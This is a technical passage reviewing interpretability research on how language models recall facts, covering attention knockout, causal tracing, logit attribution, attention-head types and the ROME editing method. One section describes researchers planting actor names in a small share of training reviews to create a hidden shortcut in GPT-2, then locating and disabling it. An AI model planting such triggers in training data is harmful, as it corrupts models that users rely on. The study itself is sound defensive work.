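Ghosal and colleagues suggest training on popular facts first and obscure ones later, but they did not test this. Zucchet and colleagues tried something similar when training from scratch. They trained a model first on a small group of people, which shortened the plateau, and then on everyone. With 128,000 people, it reached an accuracy of 94.9%. To check whether concentrating on fewer people was enough to explain this result, they trained another model on 83,000 people alone. It learned nearly all of them, which would be only 63.3% of the full 128,000.

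### Stating facts indirectly

Another remedy is to avoid putting the subject and object side by side. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for a particular animal. They trained some models on direct statements in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." They trained others on passages that gave the colours of several cities and then the colour of Andoria's capital. To connect Andoria with Copperton, a model had to match the colours.

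They then compared the probability of the right city after "is" and after "is not". In Llama 3 8B, direct statements led to almost identical probabilities (a log ratio of 0.003), as if the word "not" made no difference. After the indirect passages, the right city was much more likely after "is" (a log ratio of 3.4). The models also differed in what they could do with the facts:

| Task for Llama 3 8B | Direct statements | Indirect passages |
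|---|---|---|
| Answer a simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Choose from several answers | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Name the subject, given the object | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Use the fact in a comparison | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Combine two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 showed a similar pattern, so size alone did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also undid the changes from finetuning layer by layer. After training on direct statements, success on simple questions depended mostly on changes in the middle layers, whereas after training on indirect passages it depended mostly on changes in the lowest third of the layers. They report that training on direct statements also works better if it includes resetting some parameters, which makes the model forget the word associations it has learned.

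The models trained on direct statements strongly preferred Andoria's own capital to the other invented cities. This is possible only if they used the country's name, so their weakness was not the relation shortcut. They failed to account for "not", which reverses the meaning of the relation. The indirect passages list several candidates and require two steps to find the right one, so they may also have given the models trained on them practice for some of the tests.

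### Practising other ways of asking

Varied wording helps even if the facts to be recalled appear in only one form. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, using two copies of Pythia-410M. They first trained one copy on 1,000 invented capitals written as plain statements, and the other on the same capitals written in five forms, including questions and instructions. They then trained both copies on 1,000 new capitals, written only as plain statements.

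Both copies recalled more than 99% of the new capitals after "The capital of X is". Neither had seen the list form "- Capital of X:" in training, and with that prompt the first copy recalled none of the capitals while the second recalled 97.7%. Four times as much training on the new facts did not help the first copy.

The second copy had mainly learned how to respond to a request. Practice with currencies instead of capitals worked almost as well, and even practice with wrong capitals helped considerably. But rewording alone was not enough. When the researchers showed 5% of the new facts in other request forms, recall of the remaining facts from the list form rose to 38.1%, compared with 0.3% when they showed the same share as reworded statements. The benefit was also limited, since recall from "X's capital is" rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%.

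Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the last position. They kept the list prompt but replaced the model's internal state at that position with the state from "The capital of X is", and recall rose from 0% to 96.3%. A state from a prompt about a different country worked nearly as well. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect, so the model had stored the fact and gathered what it needed about the country. An unsuitable state at the last position could make the attention heads there miss a fact that the subject's vector contains. That would resemble the hidden knowledge in Ghosal and colleagues' theory, but here the cause is the form of the request rather than the obscurity of the training subjects.

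## Blocking attention and restoring internal states

An attention plot can suggest that a model ignores the subject, but testing this requires intervening inside the network. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject should barely affect the answer if the model relies on the relation alone, but should make the answer much less probable if the model is recalling the fact.

### How attention knockout works

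Geva and colleagues made this cut with a method they call attention knockout. They add a term to each attention score before the softmax:

$$A_{N,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_N \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{N,j}\right)$$

$M_{N,j}$ is 0 for ordinary tokens and minus infinity for blocked ones. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so a blocked token gets no weight, and the softmax shares out its weight among the other tokens. Here is what happens to one head with invented weights:

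| Blocked tokens | The | capital | of | Poland | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| "Poland" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| "capital of" | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| "The capital of" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Blocking "Poland" slightly raises the weight on "capital". Blocking "The" as well as "capital of" more than triples the original weight on "Poland", because "The" was the attention sink.

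An experimenter records the probability of the model's answer, blocks attention to the chosen tokens in every head across several neighbouring layers, and records the probability again. Repeating this with the window of blocked layers centred on each layer in turn shows at which layers the connection matters. Researchers usually report the relative change, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 is reported as a 60% drop.

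### When the relation and the subject arrive

Geva and colleagues tested the 48-layer GPT-2 XL with windows of nine layers and the 28-layer GPT-J with windows of five. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, taken from CounterFact, a standard set of facts.

Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to all the other tokens except the last one lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. This difference in layers is the main evidence that the relation reaches the last position before the subject does. The drop from blocking the subject also counts against the relation shortcut as the usual source of correct answers, since blocking the subject would have little effect if the model were right only because the common answer happened to fit.

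Information about the subject came mostly from the last token of its name. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the earlier tokens of the name usually didn't lower the answer's probability, but blocking the last one typically lowered it by 50% to 100%. Blocking the relation's tokens in a single layer of the model made no clear difference, which suggests that the model processes the relation over several layers.

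Geva and colleagues also tested the extraction step of their account. They converted each attention layer's contribution at the last position into scores for each token, and checked whether the highest-scoring token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the share to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it to 31.5%. Extraction therefore depended about equally on both parts of the prompt.

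When the relation came before the subject, as in "The capital of Poland is", blocking attention to the relation did more damage, and the damage spread across all the layers. Geva and colleagues attribute the difference to the first position, because blocking attention to it was usually harmful whatever token it held. The greater damage therefore does not necessarily mean that models rely more on the relation in such prompts.

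They repeated the experiment without blocking attention to the first position. The largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the non-subject tokens shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) found something similar in GPT-2 Small, on tasks where the model had to reproduce items from its prompt. For most positions, disrupting attention to the position impaired recall only of nearby items, but disrupting attention to the first token impaired recall across the whole prompt.

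Some of the damage from a knockout can therefore come from removing the attention sink. In the table above, a head that had been mostly idle passes on three times as much from "Poland" and "is". Removing the sink does not explain all the damage, since clear peaks for both the subject and the relation remained when the first position was not blocked.

### Causal tracing

Knockout shows which connections information passes through. Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), looks for the places in the network that hold the information. It compares three runs of the same prompt:

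1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, which usually makes the answer much less likely.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the noise but puts back one saved state, at one position and layer, and lets the model compute the rest.

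If the answer becomes likely again, the restored state must contain something about the subject that the model needs. A common measure is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If noise lowers the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.40 to 0.05 and restoring one state raises it to 0.26, that state recovers 60% of the loss.

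Meng and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, using noise with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run. In the noisy run, restoring the single most effective state at the subject's last token raised it to 19.5%. Researchers who trace the MLPs separately usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, because each layer contributes little (*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026).

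Causal tracing corrupts only the subject, so it cannot locate the relation's contribution. If an answer comes from the relation alone, adding noise to the subject barely changes the answer's probability, and there is nothing to restore. The difference in probability between the clean and corrupted runs is therefore itself a test for the relation shortcut.

Saynova and colleagues made this comparison for the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely in 22 of them and removed less than 40% of its probability in another 37. Some of these prompts strongly hint at the answer, such as one about somebody who plays the sport of "ice", which the model completes with "hockey". In the remaining 95%, the noise removed at least 40% of the answer's probability. The noise tended to have a smaller effect on prompts where a separate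 check had found prompt bias (a correlation of −0.41).

### Four kinds of prediction

A correct answer can still be a lucky guess or an inference from somebody's name. Saynova and colleagues separate these cases with a method called PRISM, which applies three criteria to a model's prediction:

- The prediction must complete a fact. After "was born in", for example, it should be a place, and not "the".
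- The model must be confident. The same prediction has to be among its top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt.
- The prediction must not depend on a superficial cue. The researchers check for words shared by the subject and the answer, for answers suggested by a person's name, and for prompt bias. They also use Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model has memorised the fact.

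The criteria give four kinds of prediction. These examples are from GPT-2 XL:

| Kind | How the researchers find examples | Prompt | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | Nara also enjoyed success in | the |
| Guesswork | Little-viewed subjects, with an answer that appears for only one wording | Sonar Kollektiv originated in | Russia |
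| Heuristics | Invented subjects, with a confident answer that matches one type of cue | Balo Windhair has a citizenship of | Canada |
| Exact recall | Well-viewed subjects, with a confident and correct answer and no detected cue | Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore |

The researchers used the same cue checks to count 510 doubtful answers among the 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They found prompt bias alone in 335, name cues alone in 155 and both in 20. Another 478 answers had no detected cue and a well-viewed subject, so they could be exact recall. The other 221 fit neither group. CounterFact has only one wording for each fact, so the researchers could not tell which answers were guesses. Eight of the prompts contain the word "not", which makes the supposedly correct answer false.

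The figure of 510 could be too high or too low. To detect prompt bias, the researchers replace the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and check whether the same answer is among the model's ten most likely answers. This test would flag "Paris" for France even if the model knew the capital, because "Paris" is a likely answer for any country. The checks also miss cases. They flagged only 172 of 365 facts about little-viewed subjects, which the model is unlikely to have memorised.

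### Knockout results for each kind

Saynova and colleagues then ran attention knockout on GPT-2 XL separately for each kind of prediction. The table gives the largest drop in the answer's probability, with Geva and colleagues' results for comparison.

| Kind of prediction | Subject blocked | Other earlier tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | No drop | 20% |
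| Generic text | 7% | 50% |
| Geva and colleagues' sample | 60% | 35–45% |

Saynova and colleagues' figure for exact recall, "15% to 45%", is ambiguous. They probably mean 15% compared with the earlier 45%, because they are arguing that these tokens matter less in exact recall than Geva and colleagues reported.

Exact recall depends mainly on the subject. Guesswork depends somewhat more on the relation than on the subject, but blocking attention to the subject still causes a 40% drop, so even these guesses depend partly on the subject.

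The heuristics group comes closest to a pure relation shortcut. When the researchers separated the two main cues, blocking attention to the subject slightly lowered the probability of answers based on names but raised the probability of answers based on prompt bias. When GPT-2 XL answers that Balo Windhair is a citizen of Canada, the answer evidently comes from the prompt's wording, and the name may even make it less likely. Part of the increase could be a side effect of the method, since blocking attention to the subject gives the relation's tokens more weight.

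Blocking the other tokens causes a drop of only 20% in this group, which is odd if the answers come from the wording. However, the knockout does not block the last token, which is also part of the wording. Saynova and colleagues suggest that MLPs at the last position produce the answer from that token and some earlier information, but say that the small effects need further analysis.

PRISM does not include the case that worried Ghosal and colleagues, in which a model has stored a fact but gives a generic answer instead. Its exact-recall group contains only correct answers, and its guesses are all about subjects that few people look up. The results link reliance on the relation to missing knowledge, but they don't show whether a model also neglects subjects it has stored facts about. A direct test would measure how much a model's wrong answers depend on the subject when it has stored the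 fact but fails to recall it. Cheang and colleagues blocked the subject for wrong answers in newer models, but they used the result to sort the errors and did not check whether the model had stored the right answer.

### What a mixed sample hides

Suppose half of a sample is exact recall and half is guesswork. Using 15% for the disputed figure, blocking the subject causes an average drop of 60%, and blocking the other tokens causes an average drop of about 33%. These averages are close to what Geva and colleagues found, but they don't describe either half. The subject matters about five times as much as the relation in one half and slightly less than the relation in the other.

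Saynova and colleagues think the earlier results combined these two kinds of prediction. The arithmetic doesn't prove this, because the samples also differ in other ways. For example, CounterFact includes prompts that put the relation first, whereas PRISM's prompts all begin with the subject.

Mixing different kinds of predictions affects causal tracing too. In exact recall, the outputs of middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token best restored the answer, as Meng and colleagues had reported. For guesses and generic text, late states at the last position mattered most, and for heuristics no position stood out. The researchers then combined 330 cases of exact recall with 670 guesses and heuristic answers. The combined results again peaked at the subject's last token, although two-thirds of the cases did not show this pattern on their own.

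One reason is that confident answers can dominate an average. If noise lowers an answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.10, restoring a state that recovers half the loss adds 0.35. If the probability falls from 0.06 to 0.02, recovering the same share adds 0.02. Expressing each result as a share of the loss puts every case on the same scale. When the researchers did this, the peak was weaker but still present.

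A small classifier could distinguish the four kinds of prediction using only the causal tracing results, with 72% to 78% accuracy in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, compared with 25% by chance. But the tracing results also changed when the researchers chose less probable predictions of the same kind, which suggests that predictions within each kind also differ.

### The relation in other languages

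*Paths Not Taken* applied attention knockout to Llama-3.2-3B with the same facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. Word order varies between these prompts. For example, the English prompt about Canada's official language names the relation first, while the Chinese and Japanese ones start with Canada. Even so, blocking attention to the subject or the relation did most of its damage in layers 10 to 20, both for English and for the other languages taken together.

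The relation signal was stronger in English than in the other languages, however. After each layer, the researchers translated the state at the last position into its most likely token, as if that layer were the final one. By layer 16, this token was a word for the relation, such as "religion", in 43.3% of the English prompts but only 32.7% of the others. The model also recalled far fewer facts in the other languages.

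To strengthen the signal, the researchers averaged the model's state at the last position over many prompts that each included five worked examples. Adding this average at layer 3 on new prompts made the relation word appear more often and improved recall. Combined with a second adjustment that helped the model translate its answers from English, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points across the languages. Some of the errors here seem to arise because too little information about the relation gets through, whereas under the relation shortcut a model relies too much on the relation and too little on the subject.

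### Retrieval at the subject and at the last position

Replacing or blocking a state also removes whatever earlier layers stored in it. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* points out that a large effect therefore does not show whether a component retrieves the fact or only passes it on. The paper's method avoids this problem by changing the model's weights instead of its states.

The researchers finetuned four models on 1,000 made-up films, each starring two real actors. They then gave the original models a test sentence that named one actor and asked for the other, and substituted the finetuned model's weights at chosen positions in the sentence. They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's top five.

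Using the finetuned weights at only the first actor's name and the last position almost matched the fully finetuned model. Using them everywhere except those two places gave near-zero accuracy. In some cases, either place was enough alone. The finetuned weights at the name could add the new fact to the actor's vector, or those at the last position could retrieve it from the actor's ordinary vector. Retrieval at the last position worked much better in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films gave similar but weaker results in Gemma.

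A subject's vector therefore doesn't always need to contain the answer. It may be enough for the last position to receive the actor's identity, since the weights there can supply the answer. That identity still has to come from the name, directly or indirectly, so blocking attention to the subject can interfere with both kinds of retrieval. A large drop shows that some information about the subject was necessary, but that information could be the answer or only the subject's identity.

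### Information that takes another route

Even when the last position's attention to a name is blocked, information about the name can reach it through later words, such as "citizen" in "Thomas Ong is a citizen of". Blocking attention to "citizen" closes this indirect route. Since all of PRISM's prompts put the subject first, its results may understate how much the subject matters and overstate how much the relation does.

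The opposite can happen in "The capital of Poland is", where "Poland" can take in information about the relation. Geva and colleagues acknowledge the problem and block several layers at once to reduce it. They argue that a connection is critical if blocking it causes a large drop, even if some information still gets through by another route. But a small drop does not show that the information was unimportant, because the model may have gotten it another way.

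Niwa and colleagues found an indirect route of this kind by blocking attention to the year in prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The answer's probability fell when they stopped the subject from attending to the year in the early and middle layers, and when they stopped the last position from attending to it from the middle layers onwards. Information about the year therefore reached the answer both directly and through the subject.

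To see what the subject's vector had gained, they took two prompts that differed only in the year and copied the state at the name's last token from the first to the second. This made the answer for the copied year more likely and the answer for the second prompt's own year less likely, and hardly affected the answers for other years. A general "2010" signal estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the vector for Ronaldo had become specific to Ronaldo in that year. A relation that comes before the subject might shape the subject's vector in a similar way, but in these prompts the relation came after it.

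### Unnatural states and small models

A model rarely, if ever, gives a subject exactly zero attention in every head of several consecutive layers. Some of the damage from a knockout may therefore come from putting the network into a state that never occurred in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push internal states outside their natural range.

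This does not always spoil the result. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) measured how often an intervention's success in changing a model's answer depended on abnormal activity in later layers. For standard methods of replacing states, this happened in at most 0.8% of cases in any model or task. The finding gives some reassurance about copying states between natural prompts, as Niwa and colleagues did. It is weaker evidence about attention knockout or the noise in causal tracing, which do not substitute a state from another ordinary prompt.

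Another limitation is that the models in these studies, even the newer ones, are small by current standards. The detailed knockout results of Geva and colleagues and of PRISM come from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. Dependence on the subject seems to be widespread. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found that blocking the subject also clearly lowers the right answer's probability in Mamba models, which are not transformers. Where recall happens varies more between models. When *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* disabled individual layers, the early MLPs proved important in GPT and Llama models, while Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen also relied heavily on early attention layers.

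## What individual attention heads contribute

Attention knockout can show that the prediction depends on information the last position gets from "Poland", but not whether that information directly raises the logit of "Warsaw" or only identifies the country. Direct logit attribution can help distinguish these cases because it measures how much each component's output directly raises or lowers the logits of particular next tokens.

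### From a head's output to support for an answer

After the last layer, the model computes the logit of each possible next token $a$ by multiplying the final vector with a vector $u_a$ that belongs to that token. Since the final vector is a sum of component outputs, the logit is a sum too, with one part per component. A head's output is itself a sum over the tokens it attends to, so researchers can split its part further:

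$$c_j(a) = A_{N,j}\; u_a^\top W_O v_j$$

Here $c_j(a)$ is the support that the head passes from token $j$ to answer $a$. Unlike the length of a vector, it varies by answer. The model rescales the final vector before computing the logits, so researchers hold the scale fixed at its value in the full run to make the separate contributions add up to the total.

Suppose one head processes "The capital of Poland is" as follows, with invented numbers:

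| Token | Weight | Support for "Warsaw" | Support for "Paris" | Support for "złoty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.30 | 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 | 0 |
| Poland | 0.20 | 0.20 × 5 = 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 × 6 = 1.2 |
| The, of, is | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole head | 1.00 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The relation alone would favour "Paris", and the subject alone would favour "złoty". "Warsaw" wins because it gets support from both.

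Attribution usually identifies important heads more reliably than attention weights do, according to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026). The paper tested models on questions whose answers were hidden in a long text but worded differently there. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads that contributed most to the right answer lowered the score from 0.401 to zero, while disabling the top 50 ranked by attention lowered it to 0.148. The two rankings did about equally well in two other models, and ranking by attention worked better in Gemma-3-27B. Disabling the retrieval heads hardly affected recall of stored facts, so they matter for reading a prompt rather than for recall.

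### Three kinds of heads

Chughtai and colleagues applied the split by token to factual recall, mostly in Pythia-2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and kept only facts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens. For each relation, they separately averaged each head's support for the right answer from the subject's tokens and from the relation's tokens. They called a head a subject head if the subject's share was more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

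Subject heads extract much the same attributes whichever relation the prompt is about. One supports "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about which country he is from. Another specialises in sports and similar things and produces "fight" for the Colosseum. A few subject heads do attend more to the subject when the relation matches their speciality, but Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of examples, all involving countries.

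Relation heads boost many possible answers, largely regardless of the subject. For "England has the capital city of", the strongest one mostly boosted words such as "city" and "metropolitan", but also London, Paris, Delhi and Dublin. To check for a less obvious dependence on the subject, the researchers swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes. On average, this did not make the right sport less likely. The same swap for countries slightly reduced the right answer's lead.

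Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation's words led one mixed head to support "games" (1.08) slightly more than "basketball" (1.03). Adding the support from the name put "basketball" ahead, with a total of 1.43 to 1.35 for "games". Support from the subject does not always help. A different mixed head correctly supported "Rome" for the Colosseum but wrongly supported "Paris" for the Taj Mahal.

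The MLPs at the last position also boost answers that fit the relation, mostly the same ones for every subject. On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, their combined output boosted the first tokens of Niger and Burkina Faso most, and did not single out France.

### How the contributions add up

Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares exclude several components that lowered that logit. Relation heads and MLPs together supplied more than half of the total, and their direct contributions mostly did not depend on the subject.

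That may sound like the relation shortcut, but support that every capital receives equally cannot make "Paris" beat "Warsaw". Let $s_a$ be the total support for answer $a$ from the subject and $r_a$ the total from the relation. If nothing else distinguishes the two answers, "Warsaw" beats "Paris" when

$$s_{\text{Warsaw}} - s_{\text{Paris}} > r_{\text{Paris}} - r_{\text{Warsaw}}$$

The right side is how much more the relation supports "Paris" than "Warsaw", regardless of how much it supports capitals in general. In the invented example, the relation favours "Paris" by 0.3 and the subject favours "Warsaw" by 1.0. The model would take the relation shortcut and answer "Paris" only if the subject favoured "Warsaw" by less than 0.3, for example because the weight on "Poland" dropped from 0.20 to 0.05.

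Chughtai and colleagues call this way of combining evidence additive. They compare it to a model that recognises multiples of 6 by adding one point if a number is divisible by 2, adding another if it is divisible by 3, and subtracting 1.5. Passing only one test leaves the score at −0.5, so only multiples of 6 get a positive score.

To test whether recall needs all the parts, they removed what each kind of component adds directly to the logits. They reported the results as losses, which correspond to these typical probabilities of the right answer:

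| Relation | Nothing removed | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 24% | 9% | 1.3% | 7% | 1.1% |
| Country of a landmark | 60% | 17% | 1.6% | 9% | 21% |
| Sport of an athlete | 51% | 45% | 9% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Main nutrient of a food | 20% | 1.0% | 17% | 7% | 1.0% |

For capitals, landmarks and sports, removing the relation heads harmed recall more than removing the subject heads did. The model may still have relied heavily on the subject, since mixed heads also pass on information about it. Without enough support from the relation, the right answer competes with everything else the model associates with the subject, such as "Rome" when the question is which country the Colosseum is in.

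These results describe successful recall, because the researchers excluded facts that the model did not come close to getting right. They did not test whether wrong answers arise when support from the subject is too weak. Each relation head did favour some answers over others in much the same way for every subject, which such errors would require. But the favoured answer is not necessarily the most common one. For a question about England's capital, the MLPs most favoured Budapest and Oslo.

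### Relation words that carry the subject

In Chughtai and colleagues' prompts, the subject comes before the relation, so even a relation head can pick up information about the athlete from a word like "sport".

The clearest example comes from the larger Pythia-6.9B. One head's support for an answer came almost entirely from the relation's words, yet it favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers used attention knockout to stop the relation's words from attending to the name, the head supported the same set of sports whichever athlete the prompt named. The information about the athlete must therefore have reached the head through the relation's words.

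A similar check on mixed heads in Pythia-2.8B gave weaker evidence. For 18 combinations of head and prompt, the researchers ranked all tokens by how much support they received from the relation's words. Blocking the earlier relation words from attending to the subject lowered the right answer's rank in 11 cases, raised it in three and left it unchanged in four. For the Colosseum, one head ranked "Italy" first before the blocking and 77 places lower afterward. But the typical change was only about two places. The average drop was 167 places, almost entirely because of one case in which the right answer already ranked below 22,000th.

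When the subject comes before the relation, high attention to the relation is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores the subject. In a question like "What is Vanessa Angel's occupation?", a finetuned model could attend less to the name and more to "occupation" and still receive information about the actor. This is another reason to be cautious about the attention plot of Ghosal and colleagues.

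### Subject information that is not yet an answer

Attribution can also understate the subject's role, because a head may pass on the subject's identity, which the MLPs then use to produce the answer. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* examined this possibility with a method called Token Lens. Like the norm measure for a whole layer, Token Lens adds up what all the heads in the layer read from a chosen group of tokens, but it converts the sum into logits instead of measuring its length.

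*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on prompts that asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the middle layers, attention to the subject's tokens mainly raised the logit of the subject itself. It raised the answers' logits much less, and more clearly for cities than for songs or films. Attribution assigned most of the support for the answers to the MLPs, but blocking attention to the subject reduced this support, so the MLPs' contribution also depended on the subject.

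This differs from Pythia-2.8B, where the MLPs mostly supported the same answers for every subject. The models and tasks were different, so it is hard to say why. Weak support for "Warsaw" in what a head reads from "Poland" does not show that the model is relying on the relation instead of Poland.

Token Lens can also reveal attention that makes an answer less likely. After a model had named one city, its late layers attended to that city, and the token's negative contribution made the model less likely to repeat it. Someone who looked only at the attention weights could easily mistake this for support.

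Popovič and Färber tested how well the contributions of heads identify the relation. They gave four models the full text of a sentence with the names blanked out, asked them to fill in the blanks, and recorded each head's output just before the object. A linear classifier then predicted which of five relations the sentence expressed. It was right about 90% to 91% of the time when it used the heads' complete outputs, and about 65% of the time when it used only the part of those outputs that came from the last token of the subject. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

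Most of the usable information about the relation therefore came from other tokens, as the standard account of recall suggests. The 65% could mean that heads extract different information from the subject depending on the relation, but the classifier may also have relied on the type of subject. If the subject is a bridge, for example, the relation is more likely to be the river it crosses than a native language. The classifier also shows only what information is available in the heads' outputs, not whether the language model uses it.

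### Heads that judge a film by its actor

The relevant heads can be easier to identify when the cause of a shortcut is known. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one of two actors' names into 0.3% of the training reviews, so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. This was enough to create a strong shortcut. When they replaced the original actor in positive test reviews with the one from negative reviews, accuracy on those reviews fell from 84% to 54%.

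They exchanged internal states between reviews with different names and traced much of the effect to three heads in the last two layers. Early MLPs added information to the name's vector, and the three heads read it and shifted the prediction towards one of the labels. A name's vector contains nothing about the text that follows, so the information these heads used was fixed before the model had processed the rest of the review.

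Based on this finding, they developed Head-based Token Attribution. It selects the heads that most strongly favour one label over the other, and adds up what each word contributes to that preference through them:

$$\text{HTA}(j) = \sum_{(\ell,h) \in H} A_{N,j}^{\ell,h}\,(u_A - u_B)^\top W_O^{\ell,h} v_j^{\ell,h}$$

Here $H$ is the set of selected heads, and $A$ and $B$ are the two labels. The score distinguished the planted names from random ones about as well as LIME, an older method that used 3,000 altered versions of each review in this comparison. Head-based Token Attribution needs only one run of the model.

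With the selected heads disabled, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points instead of 30, and accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point. Disabling heads would probably not work for the relation shortcut, because Chughtai and colleagues' results suggest that recall depends heavily on relation heads, whereas the film heads contributed little to the intended task. A fix would have to reduce the extra support that relation heads give to particular answers, or strengthen the subject's contribution, while keeping the support that all suitable answers need.

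The film shortcut is also a different kind of error, because the model relies too much on a name. In factual recall, the closest equivalent is guessing someone's nationality from the sound of their surname. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that their method may be misleading when a model uses context properly, because information about a whole sentence can collect at its full stop. The full stop would then get a high score, although the punctuation mark itself is unrelated to the film.

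### When later layers change a contribution

Direct attribution assumes that what a head adds to the residual stream stays there until the end. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a small four-layer model in which this assumption fails. Six third-layer heads removed about 90% of what one first-layer head had added. Attribution gave the first-layer head large positive contributions and the third-layer heads large negative ones, and these mostly cancelled out.

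Janiak and colleagues showed that such contributions can be meaningless, using prompts such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". According to direct attribution, the early head raised the model's score for "bottom" relative to "top". But this apparent effect stayed the same when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head was not responding to the prompt's content. They recommend testing many prompts with different answers and checking attribution against experiments that replace internal states.

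*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a complication with those experiments. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the top answer and the effect on that answer of replacing the layer's output with its output from another prompt. In most layers, the effect of the replacement was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

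When an attention layer was disabled, later layers partly compensated. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some late MLPs that normally push the leading answer down did so less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost support. If a layer adds 1.0 to the logit of "Warsaw", removing it might lower that logit by only about 0.3.

Chughtai and colleagues avoided this problem by removing only the direct path from each component to the logits, so that later layers could not react. The probabilities in the table above therefore show how much the answer depends on each direct contribution in the intact model. Disabling the same heads entirely might lower the answer's probability less, because other components could compensate. This compensation is another reason a small drop after attention knockout does not show that the subject contributed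 little.

McGrath and colleagues found that early layers contribute almost nothing directly to the model's prediction, but that replacing their output has a large effect. These layers prepare information that later ones use. Attribution would assign a low score to an early head that helps the model recognise Poland, even if the model could not recall Warsaw without it.

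## Edited models: the opposite error of ignoring the relation

A model can also make the opposite error, answering from the subject and ignoring the relation. The clearest cases come from knowledge editing, which changes a chosen fact in a trained model without retraining it. For example, after an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to New York, a model may also complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York".

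### How an edit works

Meng and colleagues introduced the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in the same paper as causal tracing. It treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that receives a key vector and returns a value vector. The key $k^*$ is the vector that enters this matrix at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over several preceding texts. ROME first uses gradient descent to find a value $v^*$ that would make the model complete "Eiffel Tower is located in" with "New York". It then replaces $W$ with

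$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

where $C$ is a matrix estimated from the keys that occur in Wikipedia text. The new matrix returns $v^*$ for the key $k^*$, and close to its old output for keys that are sufficiently different. MEMIT, a later method, spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once.

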